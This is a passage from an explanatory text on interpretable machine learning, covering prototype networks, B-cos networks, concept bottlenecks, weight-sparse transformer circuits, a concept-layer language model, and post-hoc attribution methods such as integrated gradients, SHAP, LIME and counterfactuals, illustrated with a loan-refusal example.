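Labelling 112 attributes takes a lot of work, and some differences between two birds may not have a name. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that needs only the species labels. It compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs.

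A conventional image network first converts the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, each described by a vector *z* of 128 to 512 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten *prototypes* for each species, which are vectors of the same length. Its similarity score for a prototype *p* is

max over all *z* of log[(‖*z* − *p*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*‖² + *ε*)],

where ‖*z* − *p*‖ is the distance between the two vectors and *ε* is a small constant. If *ε* is 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7, and very distant vectors score close to zero. The network takes the best match anywhere in the photograph and adds up the weighted scores for each species.

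Training has three stages. In the first, the network and the prototypes learn together to minimise

(classification error) + *λ*₁ × (distance to the nearest prototype of the right species) − *λ*₂ × (distance to the nearest prototype of any other species),

with squared distances averaged over the training images. At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers and has no picture. The second stage replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training photograph of its species, so that it corresponds to a real patch. Chen and colleagues prove that if these replacements are small enough, the network's confident correct predictions stay the same. The last stage adjusts the weights on the scores and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero. Otherwise the network could rely on arguments such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

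In one example, the network correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scores 6.499 against a stored head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing. If each comparison has a weight of 1, the two add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's total. A user can see the matching patches side by side, with the points each match contributed.

Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six existing networks and tested them on cropped photographs of birds. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points (81.5 to 78.0 percent) to a gain of 2.9 (75.1 to 78.0). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best networks of the time. But each network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so a combination of three can have 6,000. A user could still check the few matches that add the most to a score, but would struggle to look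 through the whole model.

The more serious difficulty is that the formula measures similarity as the distance between two vectors that the network has learned to produce, and nothing in the training requires that distance to agree with what people find similar. When the program displays two heads side by side, a person may assume that the network matched the shape of the beak, when it actually matched the colour or texture of the feathers. The displayed patch can also leave out part of the image that affected the match. Each position in the grid corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but in a deep network its vector can depend on a much larger part of the photograph.

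Chen and colleagues checked the prototypes by looking at their closest matches. A prototype's matches generally showed the same thing, such as the yellow stripe on a warbler's wing. Prototypes whose matches came from several species were mostly pieces of background, which the researchers could remove. They explicitly did not try to measure how understandable the individual units are, so the only evidence of agreement with human judgement is examples.

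One repair is to show several patches for each prototype so that people can look for what they have in common. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) does this and also lets species share prototypes. In one case, patches from Orchard Orioles and Eastern Towhees together suggest a slender beak on a black head more clearly than a single patch could. In another, the additional patches indicate that a prototype that seemed to represent a red throat may also represent something else. Extra patches can therefore show that a description is too narrow, but people still have to guess at a better one. A firmer test would be to change the image, for example by recolouring the throat, and check whether the similarity score falls.

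### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change what every unit computes, so they need neither concept labels nor stored patches. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, 2022) introduced the design, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to more kinds of image network.

The weighted sum in an ordinary unit equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. It can be large because the two vectors point the same way or just because the weights are large. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and multiplies by the cosine again:

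B-cos(*x*; *w*) = (*ŵ* · *x*) × |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|^(*B* − 1),

where *ŵ* is the weight vector scaled to length 1. Take *B* = 2 and an input of length 10. Weights that point in the same direction as the input give 10. At an angle of 60 degrees, an ordinary unit with weights of length 1 gives 5 and the B-cos unit only 2.5. Training demands a high score for the correct class, and the network can reach one only by turning its weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

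For any given image, all the cosines are fixed numbers, so each layer amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix **W**(*x*), and the output of the whole network is exactly

*y* = **W**(*x*)*x*.

Each pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the score for that class. Black pixels normally have the value zero and could never contribute, so Böhle and colleagues also feed the network the inverse of each colour. They can then draw the weights for a class as a coloured picture, which often resembles the object. The method also works for units inside the network, and they found some that respond to bicycle wheels or red beaks.

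Ordinary networks whose units replace negative sums with zero also reduce to an exact linear map for each input, if they have no added constants. This map is as faithful to the computation for that input as a B-cos network's map, but it lacks alignment. As *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, its weights therefore don't generally have a comparable meaning, so people can't read them in the same way.

To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to a class fell on the image of that class. The B-cos version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 90.2 percent. Evenly spread contributions would score 11 percent, and a popular post-hoc method scored about 27 percent on the ordinary ResNet-50. The test shows that the maps highlight the right region, but it did not measure whether people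 correctly understand what the network detected there.

The loss in accuracy depends on the network. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9 percent, only 0.2 points below the original. The loss was 5.0 points for ConvNext-Tiny, a newer design, and 10.3 for the smallest Vision Transformer, but only 0.7 for the largest. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted already trained networks into B-cos networks. These were often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and needed a fraction of the training.

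Many of the networks tested add constants in their normalisation layers, which keep activations in a manageable range. These constants can't be attributed to any pixel, and in some models they made up most of the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes. Böhle and colleagues removed them, but some networks then learned to use the edges of the image instead. Because the edges are always present, these networks could use them to raise the scores of all classes, and used the object mainly to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The maps correctly reflected this by highlighting the edges instead of the object. Changing the training targets so that objects had to count in favour of their own class largely solved the problem. Vision Transformers still add a learned signal for each position in the image, so their maps remain incomplete.

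The equation also implies that the map explains only one image, because its weights change when the image does. Take a single unit with *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The map attributes all of it to the first input and none to the second. But setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input was lowering the output even though its contribution was exactly zero. The map correctly divides up the score but doesn't predict what an intervention will do, so it doesn't meet the agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues set for reliable statements.

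### What "by design" guarantees

All four designs, by construction, use the parts people inspect to compute the output. Probes on an ordinary network may find concepts that the network doesn't use, or may fail to find the concepts at all. On the bird photographs, probes got 9.3 percent of the attributes wrong, about three times as many as the concept bottlenecks.

The equations in these networks don't guarantee that the names used to explain them are correct. An additive network's names come from the columns of a table, so they are as accurate as the records, even where the curves are ambiguous. A concept bottleneck's names come from labels that its variables match only approximately. With prototypes and B-cos maps, the user looks at a picture and supplies the name, and neither design checks whether that name is right.

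A concept variable's name may also describe it less accurately on new kinds of images than on familiar ones. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unconstrained network got 62.7 percent of the species wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2 percent, so the concepts did help. But the bottleneck's concept error was 6.9 percent, more than twice the 3.1 percent on ordinary photographs. The pasted images may have been harder in general, but some of the variables named after wings and beaks had probably come to depend on the background, even though the model still computed every species from those variables as designed.

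## Language models built to be understandable

The concept bottlenecks for x-rays and birds started from an existing list of concepts. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which has to continue text about law, cooking, football or Python. A program that only sorts news articles can use labels such as "sport" and "business", but those labels are little help in predicting the next word.

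In a trained language model, a single unit is often active for many unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many units, so the units can't be read as a list of concepts. One proposed cause, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to prevent this sharing, while the company Guide Labs has supplied a list of concepts and trained a model to use it.

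The survey by Gao and colleagues describes two precursors, one of which is the Backpack model of Hewitt and colleagues (2023). It stores several fixed vectors for every word, meant to capture the word's different senses. To predict the next word, it adds up the vectors of the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that is never negative. The vectors for "bank" might include one that favours "loan" and one that favours "river", and a reader can see how much each contributed. But the weights depend on the rest of the text in ways that are harder to follow.

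Sun and colleagues (2025) built CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck and a side channel. Its concepts came from ChatGPT. Madsen and colleagues point out that these concepts covered only narrow tasks, such as sorting news or judging reviews.

### Transformers with almost no connections

Almost all language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each position in the list is called a channel. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its result back to them. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the other layers work on each token separately. An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that every unit is connected to nearly every channel.

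Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao of the survey.) They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit connected to only a few channels can't easily mix unrelated concepts, and spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce connections.

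To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the team wrote 20 small tasks with two possible continuations each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable started out as a set or a string.

For each task, the team looked for the smallest sufficient *circuit*, a set of connected parts that carry out one behaviour. A pruning program learned which parts to switch off by minimising both the task loss, a measure of error, and the number of parts left on. It fixed the switched-off parts at their average activation over the training text, so they no longer carried information about the input. The team usually required a loss of 0.15, which on the usual logarithmic scale means a typical probability of about 86 percent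 for the right continuation.

On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. When the team disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### The quotation-mark circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to follow completely:

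1. In the first layer, two units read the token that opens the string. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. A "type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head computes two numbers for every earlier token. The *key* controls how much weight the token will get, and the *value* is what the head will copy from it. Here the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the type classifier.
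3. At the last token, the head multiplies each key by a constant positive number, the *query*, and converts the products into weights that add up to 1. Only the opening mark has a large key, so it gets most of the weight.
4. The head thus copies the type to the last token. A positive number raises the score of the double mark, and a negative number raises the score of the single one.

The two units, the key and the value together have 41 connections, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of the circuit's parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit explains only how the model chooses between two marks, because every example in the task already calls for a closing mark. It does not explain how the model computes that a string should end at this point.

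A second circuit tracks a variable's type in two steps. First, an attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its initial value, either a set or an empty string. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and copies the type from it. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each.

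### A mistake predicted from a circuit

The third circuit allowed a stronger test because Gao and colleagues could use it to predict mistakes. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. A head in layer 2 averages a bracket detector over all the tokens so far, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 raises the score for two brackets if this average is above a threshold.

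Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15 (these numbers are invented). After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a nested one, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list still has two opening brackets, but the average has fallen to 2/40 = 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with a single bracket.

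The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use a similar average, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. The team could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

This circuit is much more entangled with the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 outside connections, and parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace it without examples made for the task. They also concede that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Drori (2026) raised the same concern in a post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

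### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it does not expect the method to ever produce a leading model.

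It therefore tried using sparse models to study dense ones. A sparse model trains alongside a finished dense model, with a *bridge* before each layer. One half of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Training penalizes inaccurate translations. It also runs computations that cross from one model into the other, and penalizes differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

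In one experiment, the input contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another experiment, they edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

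Two edits to one four-layer model are only preliminary evidence. The bridges also make the sparse model a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so its faithfulness depends on how well they translate between the two. The researchers suggest that one could train such a model only on a narrow kind of text, such as text in which a large model might deceive its users, so that it would not have to cover everything the large model can do.

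### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter elsewhere for other reasons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for descriptions of single weights that hold across a model's whole range of text. They set a weight to zero and collected the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used these places to write up to 100 candidate rules for each weight, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

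A good rule picks out only the places where the weight matters. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss. If restoring it only where the rule applies reverses 95 percent of that rise, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reverses 2 percent, the rule's score is the smaller of 95 and 100 − 2, which is 95 percent. To pass, a rule must score at least 75 percent and apply to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens is needed because a rule that applied everywhere would score 100 percent.

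The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model, two models that Drori had trained on simple stories (one sparse and one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that had a passing rule.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
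| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training corpus. Under the stricter test, the share of explained weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which is higher than the 9.6 and 15.0 percent in the last column.

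Even in OpenAI's model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the parameters have explanations, but only because they count the weights that are exactly zero. Those missing connections are easy to explain, but explaining them does little to show how the remaining ones work. But the rules mostly refer to a token and its immediate neighbours, so a weight that matters only inside an open string would probably fail the test even if a person could easily describe it. More weights may therefore be understandable than the table suggests.

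The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, though in one case this was still informative. A unit in OpenAI's model seemed just to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine input weights distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other things.

### A library of 33,000 concepts

In Steerling-8B, Guide Labs instead kept the transformer dense and placed a layer of named concepts just before the output. The measurements of the model described here are the company's own.

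Madsen and colleagues first built a library of named concepts. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model attached about 500 million tags to them. For a passage about rare creatures in a Pokémon game, the tags covered the subject, the purpose (a how-to guide) and the neutral tone. Software sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates, leaving over 33,000 concepts. Finally, a smaller network used the library to label 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

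A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so the team ran a study with human annotators. For each of 100 concepts, the annotators saw only the words unusually frequent in passages with that concept, and had to name what the words had in common. They judged 55 percent of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27 percent to be borderline and 17 percent to be noise.

For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated competing names from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team had chosen them. The library's names were at least as good as human ones in this sample, which covers about one concept in a thousand. But the study compared names with words in the corpus, not with the variables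 that Steerling-8B later learned. The evidence for those variables comes from a language model, which compared each concept's name with the tokens that the concept promotes most and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. For each token, the transformer produces a vector *h*, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

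*h* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*.

Each *K*ᵢ is a learned vector for a named concept, and *k*ᵢ is its activation, between 0 and 1. The *U*ⱼ are vectors for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and *ε* is the residual. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

Every possible output token *y* has its own vector *W*ᵧ, and its score is the product *h* · *W*ᵧ. The score therefore splits in the same way:

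score(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + *ε* · *W*ᵧ.

Suppose the text is "The striker scored a late" and the candidate is "goal". With invented numbers, the split might be:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "football" (activation 0.8 × product 6.25) | 5.0 |
| "match reports" (0.5 × 5.0) | 2.5 |
| Other named concepts | −0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.5 |
| Residual | 1.5 |
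| Total | 12.0 |

If someone sets "football" to zero and holds the other parts fixed, the score falls to exactly 7.0. But "football" may also add 4.8 to the score of "penalty", in which case it barely affects the choice between the two words.

The sum is always exact because *ε* is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact even if the vectors subtracted from *h* and their names were arbitrary. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the named variables represent what they are named after. To keep the residual small, Madsen and colleagues penalise the model for leaving too much unexplained and randomly blank out parts of the residual during training.

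After the main training stages, the concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the score on average and the residual for the rest, measured by the absolute sizes of the three parts. The 87.6 percent includes unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of a prediction a reader could put into words. In the example, the same measure gives (7.0 + 3.5)/12 = 87.5 percent, and it would give the same result if the named concepts contributed 0.5 and the unnamed ones 10. The team also tried removing the residual, but this harmed the model's abilities too much.

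Users can also steer what the model writes by changing a concept. The first version responded poorly when the team added a concept's vector inside the transformer. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active at any strength, because training had not included such changes. After the team added training phases with these changes, steering brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in a prompt to the earlier version had, but produced worse text. A language model acting as judge gave the steered text 1.25 out of 2 for showing the concept and 1.06 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for the prompted text.

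### The cost of the concept layer

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models averaged 57.8 percent, ranging from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The team describes their model as within about 10 percent of its peers, which is roughly right for the average but not for the best of them. The gap was larger after further training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B scoring 33.6 percent on a different set of benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4.

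These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer alone reduces performance, because the models also differ in data, computing power and training method. The team ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. For ordinary models that predict the next token, using ten times the computing power reduced the loss by about 13 percent without the layer and 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11 and 15 percent.

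The layer probably does not make models learn faster. The library has the same size in every model, so it accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues point out that this handicaps the small models and exaggerates the improvement with size. But the experiments suggest that the loss in performance from the layer doesn't grow with scale, at least within the range they covered.

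Models from larger training runs separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly, detected the named ones more accurately, and relied less on the residual. The team found that concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of Steerling-8B's scores. Extrapolating from the small models, it had predicted 91.5 percent using computing power alone and 84.4 percent using model size and the amount of text as separate factors.

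Longer training did not always help. In the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap more in the information they carried. The team attributes this partly to a schedule that blanked out too much of the text and partly to giving the model fewer correct concept labels as training went on. A later training stage with a revised penalty reduced the overlap by 19 percent.

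## How a finished model's outputs are explained

Developers have to choose a concept bottleneck or a sparse transformer before training starts. Most people who want an explanation don't have that choice, because the model already exists and may belong to someone else. Post-hoc methods explain the model as it is, without sacrificing predictive performance, which Lipton counts as an advantage.

Many of these methods produce a *feature attribution*, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They define "contributed" in different ways, and a very small example is enough to bring out the differences. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan if the applicant has arrears on another debt or a low income. Let *a* = 1 stand for arrears and *b* = 1 for a low income, with 0 for their absence, and let an output of 1 mean refusal. Some methods need a formula that also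 works between 0 and 1, so let the model compute

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*,

which is 0 for someone with neither problem and 1 for anyone with at least one. The applicant here has both and wants to know why the lender refused.

### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method is to replace one input with a value that stands for "absent", called the *baseline*, and measure how far the output falls. An analyst covers a photograph one patch at a time, or a text one word at a time. The analyst only needs to be able to query the model and to decide what "absent" means. For a model that assesses applicants' finances, the baseline could be an applicant with no arrears and an adequate income.

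If we remove the arrears, the output is *f*(0, 1) = 1, so the lender still refuses. The same happens if we remove the low income instead, so the scores are (0, 0). Both zeros are correct, because neither fact made a difference while the other was present. But an applicant would be wrong to conclude that arrears and income had nothing to do with the refusal, since they are the only inputs the model uses.

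Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods work by removing inputs and differ in only three choices: how they remove an input, which behaviour they measure (such as one prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how they combine the measurements into scores. By combining these choices in new ways, they created more than 60 further methods. An analyst therefore makes these choices before computing any scores, and someone who sees only the scores won't know what was chosen.

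### Gradients

An analyst who has the weights of a neural network can calculate slopes instead of removing anything. The *gradient* for an input is the rate at which the output rises as that input increases and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to photographs. If *S*(*I*) is the network's score for a class and *I*₀ is the photograph, then for images very close to *I*₀

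*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀.

The slopes of a network's output with respect to each pixel value give a linear approximation of the network near one photograph. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute slope among its colour channels and drew the results as a picture called a *saliency map*. A single backward pass through the network, which is also used in training, gives the slopes for all pixels, whereas removing patches of the photograph requires a new query for each patch.

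A bright pixel in the map is one where a small change would alter the score a lot, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. In the loan example, the slope for arrears is 1 − *b* and the slope for low income is 1 − *a*, so this applicant gets (0, 0) again. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simpler case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if the input were 0. Lipton adds that a saliency map is valid only for the exact image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

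Maps of individual pixels also tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM therefore uses a late layer of the network, whose activations form a stack of coarse grids. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry heat map, enlarged to the size of the photograph.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat regions by measuring the slope all the way from the baseline to the actual input. For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the score of input *i* is

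(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*.

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average slope along the way. In the loan example, the line passes through the points (*α*, *α*), where the slope for arrears is 1 − *α*. This slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is 0.5. The same is true for low income, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

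The inputs' contributions add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. Contributions calculated with this method, called *integrated gradients*, always add up to that difference, so analysts can use the total to check their arithmetic. Software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at points along the line from the baseline to the applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right value.

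Those points can be a problem because they can describe applicants who cannot exist, such as one with half an arrears record. The formula 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)² gives the same decision as *a* + *b* − *ab* for all four possible applicants, but integrated gradients now assign one third to arrears and two thirds to low income. Both sets of scores are correct for their formulas, and they differ only because the formulas behave differently for the impossible applicants.

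### Shapley values

Removing either fact alone gave zero because the other was enough to keep the output at 1. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, address this by averaging each fact's effect over every possible order of adding the facts. For each order, we start from the baseline, add the facts one by one, and note how much each changes the output. If we add arrears first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and low income then adds nothing. In the other order, low income adds 1 and arrears add nothing. The average is therefore 0.5 for each fact.

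For *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used Shapley values in a method for explaining models, called SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add one score for each input present to a base value, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The base value and scores must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get a score of zero, and if the model is changed so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score must not fall. The proof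 assumes that someone has already defined what it means for an input to be missing, so the scores are unique only for a given definition.

The calculation takes a lot of computing because even thirty inputs form more than a billion sets. Software usually examines a sample of these sets or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agreed on the refused loan, but they can disagree. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, £100,000 based on income and £300,000 based on the value of a house, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole £100,000 to income, because the income limit is the smaller one at every point along the line. Shapley values attribute £50,000 to each limit, because the loan stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, give a similar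 example and concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model that imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one input. Their method, LIME, has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person recognises, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
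2. Make many copies with a random selection of parts missing, by deleting words or greying out patches, and record the model's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the recorded outputs, and report its coefficients.

The surrogate *g* is the one that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *Ω*(*g*),

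where *z* runs over the copies, *Ω* penalises a complicated surrogate, and the weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* from the original grows. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph that Google's Inception network had classified as an electric guitar, with a probability of 32 percent, although the guitar was acoustic. The highlighted patches included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was at least a reasonable one. Parts like these can't express everything, though. No selection of patches would explain why a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

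In the loan example there are only four possible copies, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four have the same weight and *Ω* plays no role, the best linear fit is

*g* = 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

The scores are again (0.5, 0.5), but the surrogate is wrong by 0.25 for every applicant. It predicts 1.25 for the applicant with both problems. A user who sees only the two scores cannot see this error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest also measuring and displaying how well the surrogate fits the copies.

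LIME normally gives more weight to copies closer to the original, which changes the scores. If each removed fact halves a copy's weight, each score drops from one half to one third. If copies lose nearly all their weight with each removal, the scores approach zero, as with single removals. An analyst can therefore get any score between 0 and 0.5 by adjusting *σ*. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares several such weighting schemes and finds no general reason to prefer one.

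Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. The complete input and the pure baseline get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model's output exactly on both. With four inputs, copies that keep one or three of them get a weight of 1/4, and copies that keep two get 1/8. LIME's random choice of copies is itself a source of uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out.

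### Counterfactuals

A rejected loan applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to the decision than about how to get the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggest telling applicants what would have had to differ for the loan to be approved. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. Such a statement is called a *counterfactual explanation*, and it can be exactly true without anyone looking inside the model.

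To find one, a program searches for an altered applicant *c* who is as close as possible to the real applicant *x* but gets the desired output *T*. Mittelstadt and colleagues write the search as

min over *c*, max over *λ*, of *λ*(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*),

where *d* measures distance. The maximum over *λ* makes any failure to reach *T* prohibitively costly, so the search ends with the nearest applicant whom the model would accept. In the loan example *T* is 0, and only an applicant with neither problem gets that output. The counterfactual is that both facts would have had to be different.

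Counterfactual explanations need no baseline, but someone has to choose how to measure the distance between the original case and the altered one. For example, they must decide whether paying off £1,000 of arrears is a bigger change than earning £1,000 more a year. Wachter and colleagues don't settle on one measure. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change, such as their age. A counterfactual also holds everything else constant, but in practice one change can cause others. Someone who earns more by changing jobs will have been in the new job for less time, which the model may also take into account. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the effect of a higher income together with a change of career.

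Giving a correct counterfactual explanation of a loan decision doesn't require knowing what causes people to default. If a model gave higher scores to Capricorns, a correct counterfactual could be that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with a different birthday.

### Similar past cases

An analyst can also explain an output by showing similar past cases, like the tumours in Lipton's example. Lipton credits this idea to Caruana and colleagues (1999). The analyst runs the past cases through the trained network, stores the activations of an inner layer for each, and finds the few whose activations are closest to the new case's.

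The cases closest to the refused applicant will probably be other people with arrears and a low income whom the model also refused. A loan officer could look up whether those people had trouble with their debts. But they all have both problems, so their cases can't show whether one alone would have been enough for a refusal.

Unlike ProtoPNet, the network here reached its decision without comparing anyone, and the analyst made the comparison afterwards.

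### The same applicant under a different rule

Now suppose the lender refuses only applicants who have both arrears and a low income. The formula becomes *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, and the lender still refuses the applicant with both problems.

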